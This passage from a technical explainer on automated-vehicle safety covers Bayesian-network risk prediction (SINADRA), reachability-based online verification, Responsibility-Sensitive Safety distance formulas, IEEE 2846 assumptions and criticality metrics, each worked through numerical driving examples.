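| Danger ahead | 950 cases, 38 collisions (4%) | 50 cases, 20 collisions (40%) |
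| No danger ahead | 50 cases, no collisions | 8,950 cases, 5 collisions (0.06%) |
| All cases | 1,000 cases, 38 collisions (3.8%) | 9,000 cases, 25 collisions (0.3%) |

Overall, collisions are about 14 times as frequent after hard braking. But drivers brake hard mainly when something is already going wrong, and in those cases braking cuts the collision rate from 40% to 4%. A network that receives every cue the drivers had can learn the effect of braking separately for dangerous and normal situations. If an important cue is missing, such as the brake lights of a vehicle two cars ahead, the network may learn from the bottom row that braking is dangerous. Even with all the cues, it has only 50 examples of drivers continuing towards a danger without braking hard.

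RiskWorld takes no planned action as input, so it can identify an object that is becoming dangerous but cannot predict whether braking would help. Li and colleagues leave comparing possible actions to future work. SafeDrive predicts a different future for each plan, but recordings show how other drivers responded to only one plan per scene. RaWMPC has tried many of the bad actions, but only around simulated drivers, who may respond differently from real ones.

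The test environment can introduce the same error. In NAVSIM, the other road users don't react to the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle in moment A brakes at 6 m/s², the car 10 m behind hits it with a speed difference of 11 m/s if its driver doesn't react, but only 6 m/s if the driver brakes equally hard after 1 s. A supervisor tuned with followers who never react would therefore be too reluctant to brake, while one that assumed followers always avoid a collision would brake too readily.

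For evidence about untried actions, Ma and colleagues suggest interactive simulation, controlled experiments, natural experiments and learned models of how people respond, all of which need explicit assumptions. The problem is smaller for a supervisor than for a planner, because a supervisor considers only a few manoeuvres and their results depend largely on physics. Engineers can measure the ego vehicle's braking distance on a test track, without traffic data. The main remaining uncertainty is how people nearby will react, and the supervisor can check a range of reactions instead of relying on the most likely one.

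The ego vehicle can also choose an action that depends less on other road users' reactions. If it starts to brake at only 2 m/s², a follower 10 m behind at the same speed can take 2 s to react, then brake at 4 m/s², and the gap will still be 2 m when their speeds match. But braking this gently is enough only if the vehicle predicts well beyond 2.8 s ahead.

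## Using context to anticipate what other road users will do

The ego vehicle can brake gently only if it starts early, but the position and speed of the car ahead give it little notice. Even a perfect sensor wouldn't solve this problem in moment A, because until the driver in front brakes, the car moves exactly like one that will carry on.

The reason a driver brakes is often visible before the braking starts. Suppose a pedestrian is walking towards a zebra crossing ahead. The driver in front has to notice the pedestrian and decide to stop. The ego vehicle can start to slow down in the meantime if its sensors detect the same pedestrian.

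Suppose this gives the ego vehicle an extra 2 s. Without that time, it has 32.3 m until the point where the car ahead comes to a standstill. It covers 7 m while reacting and then has to brake at 3.9 m/s². With the extra 2 s, it can react for 0.5 s and then slow down at 2 m/s² for 1.5 s. When the car ahead starts to brake, the ego vehicle is travelling at 11 m/s with a gap of 18.3 m, and it can stop behind that car by braking at 2.1 m/s². If the driver ahead carries on instead, the ego vehicle speeds up again and has lost about 4.5 m, or a third of a second. Even fairly weak early evidence can therefore justify a mild response.

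Cues like these are attributes, and the situation description must contain them before any prediction can use them.

| Cue | Where the car gets it | What it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra crossing ahead | Lane map or camera | The car ahead slows down or stops |
| Pedestrian near the kerb, facing the road | Camera or lidar | The pedestrian steps out and the car ahead brakes |
| Brake lights two cars ahead | Camera | The car ahead brakes a moment later |
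| Slow lorry in a motorway lane | Radar | The car behind the lorry changes lane |
| Rain | Rain sensor | Pedestrians hurry and drivers notice them later |

Contextual cues give earlier warning, whichever method processes them. In *Estimating pedestrian intentions from trajectory data*, Šikudová, Malinovská and colleagues compared several machine-learning classifiers with a Bayesian network for estimating whether a pedestrian intends to use a zebra crossing. Their data contained only position and heading, and a Bayesian network with those inputs gives no earlier warning than any other method.

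### SINADRA's four steps

Fraunhofer's SINADRA framework uses Bayesian networks to include contextual cues. In *SINADRA*, Reich and Trapp (2020) criticise earlier run-time risk assessment for lacking a systematic way to assure the models during design, and outline a process for building and assuring a Bayesian network for each operational design domain. Reich, Wellstein and colleagues (2021) then turned the idea into an open-source Python component, described in *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment*.

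Using context to anticipate other road users starts with recognising the class of situation, such as following another car towards a zebra crossing. The class determines which behaviours are worth predicting and which cues help predict them. The classes need to be chosen with some care. *Motion Prediction Influence on the Pedestrian Intention Estimation Near a Zebra Crossing* (Škovierová, Vobecký and colleagues, 2018) divides the approach to a zebra crossing into several situations, one of which involves checking whether a car in front is already giving way. If it is, predicting whether it will brake is no longer useful.

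A Bayesian network then infers the probability of each behaviour the other driver might choose, such as braking hard or carrying on. In the third step, the component generates a distribution of trajectories that fit these behaviours. Finally, it assesses the risk that these trajectories pose to the ego vehicle.

Reich and colleagues demonstrated the component in the CARLA simulator, where it estimated the risk that the vehicle in front would brake. The demonstration shows that the four steps can run together, but not whether the probabilities are right for real drivers, because simulated drivers brake as programmed. Schneider and colleagues accordingly describe the component as a proof of concept.

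### How likely is the car ahead to brake?

Moment A is small enough to work through by hand. Assume that in situations of this class, the car ahead brakes hard within the next few seconds in 1% of cases. Assume also that a pedestrian is near the crossing in 40% of the cases with hard braking and in 5% of those without. The sensors now detect a pedestrian near the crossing. By Bayes' rule, the probability of hard braking is

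0.01 × 0.40 / (0.01 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.075

Of 10,000 such situations, the car ahead would brake hard in 100, and a pedestrian would be near the crossing in 40 of those. A pedestrian would also be near the crossing in 495 of the 9,900 situations without hard braking. The sensors would therefore detect a pedestrian 535 times, and the car ahead would brake hard in 40 of those cases.

The pedestrian makes hard braking more than seven times as likely, but it still happens in only about one case in 13, so an emergency stop would be the wrong response. Easing off at 2 m/s² seems reasonable, since it delays the car by only a third of a second in the other 12 cases.

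The result depends on the 5%, which engineers could easily get wrong by a factor of two:

| Share of cases without hard braking in which a pedestrian is near the crossing | Probability of hard braking once the sensors detect one |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 13.9% |
| 5% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 3.9% |

An error in the 1% prior has almost the same effect. The result is 3.9% if the prior should be 0.5%, and 14.0% if it should be 2%.

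If the sensors have a clear view of the crossing and nobody is there, the probability of hard braking falls to 0.6%. However, the car ahead may hide a pedestrian from the ego vehicle. The software then has no evidence of whether someone is there, so its estimate stays at 1%. If the tracker gives a probability of 0.7 that a detected pedestrian is real, the network can weight the two results to get 0.7 × 7.5% + 0.3 × 0.6% ≈ 5.4%.

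In the third step, the software groups trajectories that brake separately from those that carry on. The trajectories with hard braking have a weight of 7.5%, whereas the constant-velocity model in the previous section gave such a stop a probability of about one in 50 million.

On a dry road with sound brakes, the ego vehicle can stop behind the car ahead in either case, so the risk assessment predicts no collision and the cases differ only in how hard the vehicle has to brake. If a brake fault limits its deceleration to 3 m/s², the ego vehicle would need 39.7 m to stop and would hit the stationary car at 6.6 m/s (about 24 km/h). The estimated chance of that collision is 1% when the prediction leaves out the crossing and 7.5% when it includes a pedestrian there.

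### Passing the estimate to a controller

*Stochastic MPC with Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving* (2023) connects a SINADRA network to the software that drives the car. A *model predictive controller* plans the next few seconds, carries out only the beginning of the plan and then plans again. In the stochastic version, engineers formulate some of the conditions as *chance constraints*, such as

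P(gap < minimum gap) ≤ ε

where ε is a small probability that they choose. The network classifies the likely behaviour of another road user, and the controller uses these probabilities in its constraints. If the car violates a constraint anyway, an emergency braking assistant takes over.

When the probability of trouble is low, this controller can drive closer than one that must allow for every behaviour. The paper reports less conservative driving and no additional safety violations. The manufacturer, or possibly even the customer, can set the probability that the emergency brake has to intervene. It seems doubtful that customers should control this setting, since a high value would also affect pedestrians and the drivers behind, who have no say in it.

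Suppose engineers set ε to 5%. With the 1% prior, the controller may plan as if the car ahead will not brake hard. With a pedestrian near the crossing, the probability rises to 7.5%, and the controller has to leave room for hard braking. But if the engineers had wrongly entered 10% in the network where 5% is correct, the network would calculate 3.9%, and the controller would still ignore the possibility. The guarantee that violations stay below ε holds only if the network's probabilities are right. Otherwise, the emergency brake has to activate more often than intended.

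### Where the arrows and the numbers come from

The arrows of a Bayesian network reduce the number of probabilities it needs. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, so a full table needs 1,023 numbers. If no variable has more than two direct causes, the network needs only ten small tables with at most four numbers each.

Experts can supply both the arrows and the numbers, or developers can learn the numbers from recordings. Schneider and colleagues cite Wellstein's 2021 master's thesis, which presents a design method of this kind and applies it to lane changes using highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Motorway recordings suit lane changes, but they contain no zebra crossings, so they could not supply the 40% or the 5% for moment A.

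Suitable recordings would have to be extensive, because only about 100 of every 10,000 approaches to a crossing behind another car would include hard braking. With so few cases, the statistical margin for the 40% runs from about 30% to 50%, which puts the result between 5.7% and 9.2%. The 5% would be based on 9,900 cases, so it would be quite precise for the streets where the researchers recorded.

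Simulation is another source. ReSonAte, the risk framework mentioned earlier, used it to measure how the frequency of threats and the effectiveness of safety measures depend on the state of the car and its surroundings. In a CARLA example, the estimated likelihood of a collision correlated strongly with the collisions that occurred. This is evidence that the estimates rise and fall with the actual risk, but weaker evidence that they are the right size, because estimates that were all half the true value would correlate just as strongly. The paper leaves confidence bounds on the estimates to future work.

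Data alone can mislead about causal structure. Crossings often have extra street lighting, so recordings may show more hard braking under bright lamps. A network with an arrow from lighting to braking would then predict hard braking on every well-lit street, while one with an arrow from crossings to braking would predict it only where people cross. Putze, Koopmann and Neurohr (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, argue that such associations are not enough for a safety argument or for finding countermeasures. They propose measures of causal influence based on Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which separates observing a value from setting it. In this example, such a measure would estimate how much hard braking would change if somebody removed the lamps and changed nothing else.

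An independent assessor can read the finished network arrow by arrow, and engineers can check its numbers. They can vary each number within its plausible range and see whether the car's decision changes, as it did with the 5% and the controller. They can also collect all the cases in which the network gave a probability of about 7.5% and count how often hard braking followed. Of 535 such cases, they would expect about 40 to involve hard braking if the network is right and 21 if the true probability is 3.9%, a clear difference. With 50 cases, they would expect about four or two, and chance alone could explain either count.

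*LADRI* (2024), which covers the learned risk indicators that Patel also studied, contrasts its machine-learning approach with SINADRA's Bayesian networks. With a learned indicator, experts don't have to draw the arrows between a network's variables, and the indicator may pick up patterns that they overlooked, but assessors no longer have that structure to check.

### Missing causes, other cities and the wrong class

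Drivers also brake hard for dogs, potholes and turnings that they nearly missed. In the example, no pedestrian is near the crossing in 60% of the cases with hard braking. If experts calculate the probability of hard braking only from the causes they listed, it falls to zero when none of these is present, although the correct value is 0.6%. The network therefore needs an additional probability that covers all unlisted causes. Engineers can estimate it from traffic data, but they can't list every cause. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), no one can claim that any known method of searching for hazards is complete.

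The same paper warns that simplified Bayesian networks can be inaccurate if several nodes depend on a common variable. Suppose a bus is at a stop beside the crossing, and experts know that buses are four times as common in cases with hard braking as in cases without it, and pedestrians eight times as common. If the network treats the two cues as independent, it multiplies the odds of hard braking by 32, and the probability rises to 24%. But if buses matter only because passengers get off and cross the road, the bus adds no information once the sensors have detected the pedestrian, and the probability should stay at 7.5%. Drawing an arrow from the bus to the pedestrian, instead of directly to the braking, corrects the error.

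Probabilities estimated in one place can be wrong in another. In a busy centre, somebody may be near the crossing in 40% of all approaches, whether or not the car ahead brakes hard. Seeing a pedestrian there gives no information about braking, so the probability of hard braking stays at 1%. A network with probabilities from a quiet suburb would still calculate 7.5% and slow the car on 40% of approaches. The opposite mistake is dangerous, because a network with probabilities from the centre would not predict a higher risk of braking when a pedestrian is near a crossing in the suburb.

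Reich and Trapp's process for different operational design domains could in principle solve this problem, but someone has to collect data for each domain. Schneider and colleagues report only first steps towards connecting such risk models to a formal description of the domain. The ReSonAte paper suggests continuously improving the probabilities with operating data. That would help a car adapt, but the car would then be using probabilities that assessors had not approved.

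The software can also misclassify the situation. Suppose the crossing is new and missing from the map, so the software classifies moment A as following a car on an open road. The network for that class might have a prior of 0.1% and no input for pedestrians at crossings. It would then give 0.1% where 7.5% is correct, and the output would not reveal the mistake. The software could instead assign a probability to each of several classes. With 80% on the open road and 20% on the crossing, the weighted result is 1.6%, and a cautious supervisor might use the higher value of 7.5% until the class is clear.

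Moment B is difficult for a different reason, because there is no visible road user whose intentions the software could infer. A network would have to estimate the probability that somebody is behind the van. A nearby school at closing time could raise that probability, but people the sensors didn't see are hard to count. The CARLA demonstration and the highD thesis both concern visible vehicles.

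### Later use in warehouses and drones

Since the CARLA demonstration, researchers have applied the approach mainly away from public roads. Fraunhofer's *On the road with autonomous vehicles* (2023) describes a project with Hitachi on robots that share a warehouse with workers. The robot estimates how likely a person is to step into its path, based on the person's current task or on how people have previously moved at that spot, rather than always assuming the worst. This helps it judge whether it needs to brake in advance.

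Rasmus Adler, who managed the related research project, said that the method worked very well in simple environments such as warehouses and that Hitachi planned to equip its driverless forklifts with it. The team was still adapting it for robotaxis and motorway driving, and that work was due to continue until June 2024. The difference is plausible because a warehouse operator knows what the workers are supposed to be doing and can record the same aisles for months, whereas a car on a city street has to infer the plans of strangers.

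*Multi-Partner Project* (Nikolaou, Savva et al., 2025) uses SINADRA in drones that search for people after disasters. When the drone's person detector is very uncertain, SINADRA estimates how serious it would be to have missed somebody. The drone scans the area again if the estimate is high and moves on to its next task if it is low. The paper reports 99.8% accuracy for the search, but the system also included several other safety monitors, so this figure does not show how much SINADRA contributed.

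## Predicting everything that could happen within stated assumptions

A Bayesian network may give a 7.5% chance that the car ahead will brake hard, but the ego vehicle still has to cope if it does. Another kind of prediction does not use probabilities. Engineers state limits on what other road users can do, such as a top speed or maximum braking, and the software works out every future that these limits allow. If the ego vehicle's plan avoids a collision in all of them, the plan is safe as long as the limits hold, however unlikely some of those futures are.

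### From limits to a reachable set

The *reachable set* of a road user contains all positions it could occupy at a given time under the stated limits. Suppose the car ahead in moment A can accelerate, brake or swerve at no more than 8 m/s² in any direction. At constant velocity, it would be 14*t* metres further on after *t* seconds. Accelerating, braking or swerving can move it at most ½ × 8 × *t*² = 4*t*² metres from that point. After 1 s it must be within 4 m of a point 30 m ahead of the ego vehicle's present position, and after 2 s within 16 m of a point 44 m ahead.

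The second circle reaches 16 m to either side, which on a city street extends into the houses, so the software trims it with further limits. If the car doesn't reverse after stopping, it can't be closer than 28.25 m, where full braking would bring it to rest. If it doesn't exceed 14 m/s, it can't be further away than 44 m. If it also stays in its lane, only a strip about 16 m long remains. Each limit leaves the ego vehicle more room to drive but adds an assumption that a driver may violate.

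The software then checks whether these sets overlap with the area that the ego vehicle would occupy under its own plan. If they never do, the method in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) guarantees safety with respect to the behaviour and uncertainties it models. Althoff and Dolan demonstrated it in test drives with an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University. The sets can safely be larger than necessary, because a plan that avoids an oversized set also avoids the true set inside it. *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* (Gruber and Althoff) uses this to handle busy streets. Its software first computes coarse, oversized sets, which give a cautious answer quickly, and refines them if computing time remains.

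### Keeping a way out

Reachable sets grow so fast that nearly every plan lasting several seconds intersects one. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) therefore adds a fallback to each plan. The goal is *legal safety*, meaning that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. The method runs on top of an existing planner. A companion paper by Pek and Althoff, *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describes the steps in detail.

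Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane 50 m ahead and the planner's output is to continue at 14 m/s. The ego vehicle needs 23.3 m to stop, so it can follow this plan for another 26.7 m, or 1.9 s, before it has to brake. Pek and Althoff call this period the *time-to-react*. The software keeps the safe first part of the plan and adds a *fail-safe trajectory* to its end, in this case hard braking to a standstill. The vehicle may execute only this combined trajectory.

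In the next cycle the software tries to verify the planner's new plan in the same way. If the verification fails, the car keeps to the combination it has already verified, including its braking. The earlier argument for a horizon of little more than the stopping time applies here too, except that the fallback must now be safe whatever other road users legally do.

The fallback has to end in a state that stays safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place or keeping a sufficient distance behind another vehicle. The fallback manoeuvre may also be a swerve. Moving sideways by a full lane of 3.5 m takes √(2 × 3.5 / *a*) seconds at a lateral acceleration *a*, plus the reaction time. At 8 m/s², the highest value that Pek and Althoff allow, the ego vehicle in our example would take 1.4 s and travel 20.1 m, which is less than its stopping distance. At 4.8 m/s², the highest value they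 measured in their tests, it would travel 23.9 m, so braking would be better.

### What the tests found

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues tested their method on critical urban situations recorded in real traffic. The car executed only safe trajectories, even when its planner ignored other road users. This is good evidence that the safety layer doesn't depend on the quality of the planner. It is weaker evidence about how people would respond to the car, because recorded road users don't react to it.

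Pek and Althoff tested a similar system in a BMW 7-series, using foam dummies. They made one planner deliberately unsafe, so that it chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. It drove towards a dummy car at about 10 m/s without reacting, and the fail-safe trajectory stopped the BMW directly in front of the dummy. In another test, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, it swerved around a foam pedestrian. The researchers had timed the pedestrian's entry to force a swerve, so this test shows that the car can drive the manoeuvre but not how often the manoeuvre would be available. The BMW avoided a collision in all 127 test drives.

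They also wanted to know how often the system would interfere in ordinary traffic. They recorded four drives by a human on a 17 km route near Munich and afterwards checked the driver's inputs as if they had come from a planner. In the drive with the most interventions, the software attempted 6,157 verifications and failed in 101 of them, or 1.64%. Pek and Althoff examined each failure by hand:

| Cause | Failures | Justified? |
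|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Very uncertain data about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the model | 33 | No |
| Numerical trouble in the optimisation software | 14 | No |
| A vehicle leaving the mapped area | 7 | No |

The longest needless intervention would have lasted 1.75 s and slowed the car by 30%, which at 14 m/s is a mild average deceleration of 2.4 m/s². Most of the needless failures look fixable by giving the model right-of-way rules. The 26 failures caused by following too closely are harder to fix because they come from the way people normally drive.

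### The safe distance behind another car

A formula can give the worst case directly, without computing sets, as the safe distance of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) does. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They concede that no car can rule out every accident, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't prevent them from steering into it. RSS instead requires that a car never cause an accident and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by others.

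They turn five common-sense rules into mathematics. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly, must not insist on its right of way, must be careful where visibility is limited, and must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. The first of these rules leads to the safe distance. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it is assumed to, and the rear car needs some time to respond, during which it may even be accelerating. It then brakes at its guaranteed rate. The minimum distance is

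*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*_min) − *v*_f² / (2*b*_max)

where *v*ᵣ and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, *a* is the strongest acceleration during that time, *b*_min is the braking that the rear car guarantees and *b*_max is the hardest braking expected of the front car. A negative result counts as zero.

In moment A, both cars drive at 14 m/s and the ego vehicle takes 0.5 s to respond. We assume that it accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² in that time and then brakes at 6 m/s² or more, and that the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s².

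| Term | What it measures | Moment A |
|---|---|---|
| *v*ᵣρ | Distance covered during the response time at the present speed | 7.00 m |
| ½*a*ρ² | Extra distance if the ego vehicle is accelerating | 0.25 m |
| (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*_min) | Braking distance from the higher speed of 15 m/s | 18.75 m |
| − *v*_f² / (2*b*_max) | Distance the car ahead covers while it brakes | −12.25 m |
| *d* | Minimum gap | 13.75 m |

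The gap of 16 m passes. (The 13.5 m in an earlier section came from harder braking by the car ahead and no acceleration by the ego vehicle.)

The formula compares only the positions where the two cars stop, but a short proof shows that they can't collide before then. While the front car is faster, the gap grows. Because the front car brakes harder, it stays slower than the rear car once the two have reached the same speed, and the gap shrinks until both stop. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula covers the end.

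If the distance becomes unsafe, the ego vehicle has to respond within ρ and then brake at no less than *b*_min until the distance is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car ahead, provided that the car ahead brakes no harder than *b*_max and doesn't reverse. The car can check each neighbour separately and obey the strictest of the resulting limits on its acceleration. This only works because they chose duties that don't conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, that duty could conflict with braking for the car in front.

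Now suppose a brake fault reduces the guaranteed braking to 4 m/s². The third term rises to 28.1 m and the minimum gap to 23.1 m, so 16 m is too short. If the car ahead keeps its speed, the ego vehicle can restore a safe distance in about 0.9 s, including a 0.5 s response time, by braking briefly to 12.3 m/s. The proof doesn't guarantee safety during that time, because it assumes that the distance was safe until a moment ago. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² just as the fault occurs, and the ego vehicle is accelerating, they collide at 7.5 m/s.

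### What is it reasonable to assume?

Everything in the formula that concerns the other driver depends on *b*_max. If engineers set it to infinity, they treat the car ahead as if it were already standing still, and the minimum gap in moment A grows to 26 m. With cars 4.5 m long, a lane at 14 m/s then carries about 1,650 cars an hour, against 2,760 with gaps of 13.75 m. If they set it too low, the guarantee fails when the car ahead brakes harder than they assumed. If that car brakes at 10 m/s², a car following at exactly 13.75 m can hit it at up to 5.4 m/s.

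Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to fix these values, but by early 2022 regulators had fixed very few. In an overview of its coming standard, the engineering association IEEE (2022) found only two precedents. One is a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which treats any braking by the system above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. The other is a German rule that lets developers assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². At 10 m/s², the minimum gap in moment A is 16.2 m, so a gap of 16 m is 20 cm too short, although it passed comfortably at 8 m/s².

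The standard, IEEE 2846, appeared in April 2022. It covers assumptions about the *reasonably foreseeable* behaviour of others, which IEEE defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For each scenario in a set, it lists the quantities for which a safety model has to assume a limit. When the vehicle is driving behind another road user, the only such quantity is how hard that road user may brake, *b*_max. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the list includes top speed and response time. The overview gives these limits as symbols, without values. IEEE 2846 therefore requires developers to assume limits but leaves them to justify the values. A later guide, IEEE 3321-2024, covers how to find suitable values and how to update assumptions as a scenario develops.

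According to IEEE's working group, the standard doesn't cover errors of perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system. This excludes much of what can go wrong in the situation description, such as a missed pedestrian, a scooter recorded as a pedestrian, or a 15 m gap measured as 16 m. A car could have sensible limits for every object it recorded and still hit a person it failed to detect.

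### The pedestrian behind the van

The standard covers people hidden from view. In one scenario, the ego vehicle approaches a junction where a bus, a tree or a building blocks the view, and the developer has to assume limits for whoever may be behind it. Moment B happens in the middle of a street, but the developer has to make the same kind of assumption about whoever may be behind the van. The ego vehicle is travelling at 14 m/s, and it can stop within the 20 m to the van's edge only from 12.8 m/s or less.

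The ego vehicle could also avoid a collision by getting past the van before the pedestrian reaches its path. Suppose the pedestrian comes into view 1.5 m from that path and walks briskly, at 2 m/s. They reach it after 0.75 s, in which the ego vehicle covers 10.5 m. The vehicle is 4.5 m long, so it gets clear only if its front was at most 6 m from the crossing point when the pedestrian appeared. It can stop in time only if its front was at least 23.3 m away. Between those distances, it can neither get clear nor stop in time.

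It seems that driving more slowly should remove this band. At speed *v*, the ego vehicle spends

0.5 + *v*/12 + 4.5/*v* − 0.75

seconds in it. The first two terms are the stopping distance divided by the speed, the third is the time that the car takes to move its own length, and 0.75 s is the pedestrian's time. At 14 m/s the result is 1.24 s. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance, but it also means that the car takes longer to get its rear end out of the way. The first three terms add up to at least 1.72 s, a minimum that they reach at 7.3 m/s (26 km/h), so the band disappears only if the pedestrian needs about 1.7 s or more. A car that creeps past at 1.5 m/s is still in the band but does no harm, since it comes to a standstill before the pedestrian arrives.

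The pedestrian's speed is an assumption, like *b*_max. IEEE's overview lists speeds that researchers have measured, and the table applies three of them, along with the 2 m/s from the example, to the same 1.5 m distance.

| Assumed speed | Origin | Time to reach the path | Band at 14 m/s | Sideways distance that removes the band at 7.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | Average on a crossing | 1.00 s | 9.5 to 23.3 m | 2.6 m |
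| 2.0 m/s | Example | 0.75 s | 6.0 to 23.3 m | 3.4 m |
| 4.6 m/s | Fastest jaywalker in one study | 0.33 s | 0.1 to 23.3 m | 7.9 m |
| 12.4 m/s | Maximum for running in other studies | 0.12 s | 0 to 23.3 m | 21 m |

An average walking speed is no use as a limit, since many people walk faster. The highest value, 12.4 m/s, is about the top speed of the world's best sprinters. The middle value, 4.6 m/s, is credible for someone running for a bus. At that speed, the pedestrian arrives before the brakes have begun to act, however slowly the ego vehicle is driving, so a strict rule with this value would forbid the car from passing the van at a distance of 1.5 m at all.

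### Too cautious, or quietly relaxed?

Defenders of such bounds value them because other people can check them. After a collision, an investigator can work out whether the car kept its distance and whether the other driver stayed within the assumed limits. The mathematics can also be checked. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises RSS in KeYmaera X, a program for constructing and checking proofs about systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, and proves the absence of collisions in the longitudinal direction. The paper also derives Python code from the model in a way that preserves the proof. According to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, demonstrating safety by driving instead would take around 30 billion miles and would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

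Defenders also deny that the bounds make a car too cautious. *Vision Zero* (2019), which applies a variant of RSS to systems that assist human drivers, presents agile driving as one of its aims. Althoff told Tech Briefs that his group's safety module did not reduce driving performance in simulations. This is the developers' own assessment, though the small number of needless interventions on the Munich route supports it.

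Critics reply that assuming the worst case reduces performance too much, and this objection motivates dynamic risk assessment. Schneider and colleagues also consider rules such as RSS insufficient for human-like risk assessment, because such rules are based on physics and ignore how road users interact. The two examples suggest that the loss of performance depends on what is hidden. In moment A, the strictest value that a regulator has set requires the ego vehicle to drop back by 20 cm, while in moment B a credible worst case prevents it from driving on.

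Developers respond by narrowing the worst case, which invites the opposite criticism. Pek and Althoff object that RSS can't give strong guarantees because it assumes that others follow common-sense rules, and they may not. Their own method also excludes some behaviour. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) notes that Althoff's earlier work leaves out anything for which the other party would be solely responsible. If the car ahead in moment A crashes into a stationary queue and stops dead, the ego vehicle hits it at 9.4 m/s, and Pek and Althoff would hold the other driver accountable.

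Some of the narrowing comes from the parameter values. In their driving tests, Pek and Althoff limited pedestrians to 2 m/s and to an acceleration of 0.6 m/s². A person standing 5 m from the lane could then cover only 2.4 m while the ego vehicle stops, so the software may ignore them. Someone jogging at 4 m/s, a speed that IEEE's overview also lists, would cover more than 11 m in that time. Pek and Althoff disclose these limits in a table, but more people will hear the claim that such a car never causes accidents than will see the table, and few of them will ask what pedestrian speed limit the claim depends on.

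One reply is to adjust the limits during the drive. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues already allow different values for wet roads, ice and snow. On a wet road the ego vehicle may guarantee braking at only 4 m/s², but the car ahead can't brake at 8 m/s² either. If its limit is 6 m/s², the minimum gap is 19 m, compared with 23.1 m when a fault affects only the ego vehicle. The shorter gap is safe only if the road is equally slippery under both cars.

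Adjusting *b*_max to the traffic situation is more dangerous. Suppose the software detects no reason for the driver ahead to brake hard, lowers *b*_max from 8 to 6 m/s² on a dry road and lets the ego vehicle close up to the new minimum gap of 9.7 m. If the driver then brakes at 8 m/s², the cars can collide at 7 m/s. The proof is still valid, but it depends on the software's guess about the driver. Adjustments that only make the limits stricter don't have this problem. A car could always assume at least 8 m/s² and raise this to 10 m/s² when a pedestrian approaches a crossing, so that a wrong guess makes the gap a few metres longer than necessary.

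This one-way rule needs a fixed starting point, and no strict one is usable for the van. Engineers could choose a speed for passing hidden spaces and let the context lower it further, for instance outside a school. If the car is travelling at 7.3 m/s, its front would hit the pedestrian who needs 0.75 s at no more than 5.8 m/s (21 km/h). If it is travelling at 14 m/s, the impact speed could be 12.5 m/s (45 km/h). Choosing between those speeds depends on how likely it is that somebody is there and how badly they would be hurt, and a bound includes neither.

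## Turning predictions into a measure of risk

To choose a speed for passing the van, the software has to combine probability and severity into one estimate, R̂, which the supervisor compares with its threshold R_max. Driver-assistance systems often use simpler numbers, called criticality metrics. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) defines criticality as the combined risk of everyone involved if the traffic situation continues. It reviews several dozen metrics, most of which capture only some aspects of criticality.

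### Four common metrics

Time to collision and time headway both express closeness in seconds. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces time to collision to a 1972 paper by Hayward. *Required deceleration* is the gentlest constant braking that still avoids the collision, and the *brake threat number* is that deceleration divided by the maximum available. If the brake threat number is above 1, braking alone can't prevent the collision.

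The table applies all four to the worked example, with a reaction time of 0.5 s and available braking of 6 m/s². For moment B, it assumes that a pedestrian is already standing 20 m ahead.

| Metric | Moment A, both cars keep their speed | Moment A, car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² | Moment B, pedestrian in the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | Infinite | 2.3 s | 1.4 s |
| Time headway | 1.14 s | 1.14 s | 1.4 s |
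| Required deceleration | 0 | 3.9 m/s² | 7.5 m/s² |
| Brake threat number | 0 | 0.65 | 1.26 |

Time to collision normally assumes constant speeds, as in the first column for moment A. The second column uses the predicted braking instead, and the value falls from infinite to 2.3 s even though the gap and the current speeds are the same.

Small choices in the calculation also affect the result. The usual formula for required deceleration leaves out the reaction time. In moment B it gives 14² / (2 × 20) = 4.9 m/s² and a brake threat number of 0.82, which suggests that the ego vehicle can stop. Including the reaction time leaves only 13 m for braking and raises the number to 1.26. Another common formula assumes that both cars keep a constant acceleration. If the car ahead in moment A brakes at 6 m/s², this formula gives a required deceleration of 6 m/s² for the ego vehicle too, because it models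 the car ahead as reversing after it stops.

Metrics such as time to collision work best when one car follows another. At a junction, time to collision is often infinite because a simple model treats vehicles as points, and two points rarely reach the same place at exactly the same time. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* that metrics with fixed thresholds tend to miss dangerous city scenes with occlusion or several interacting road users.

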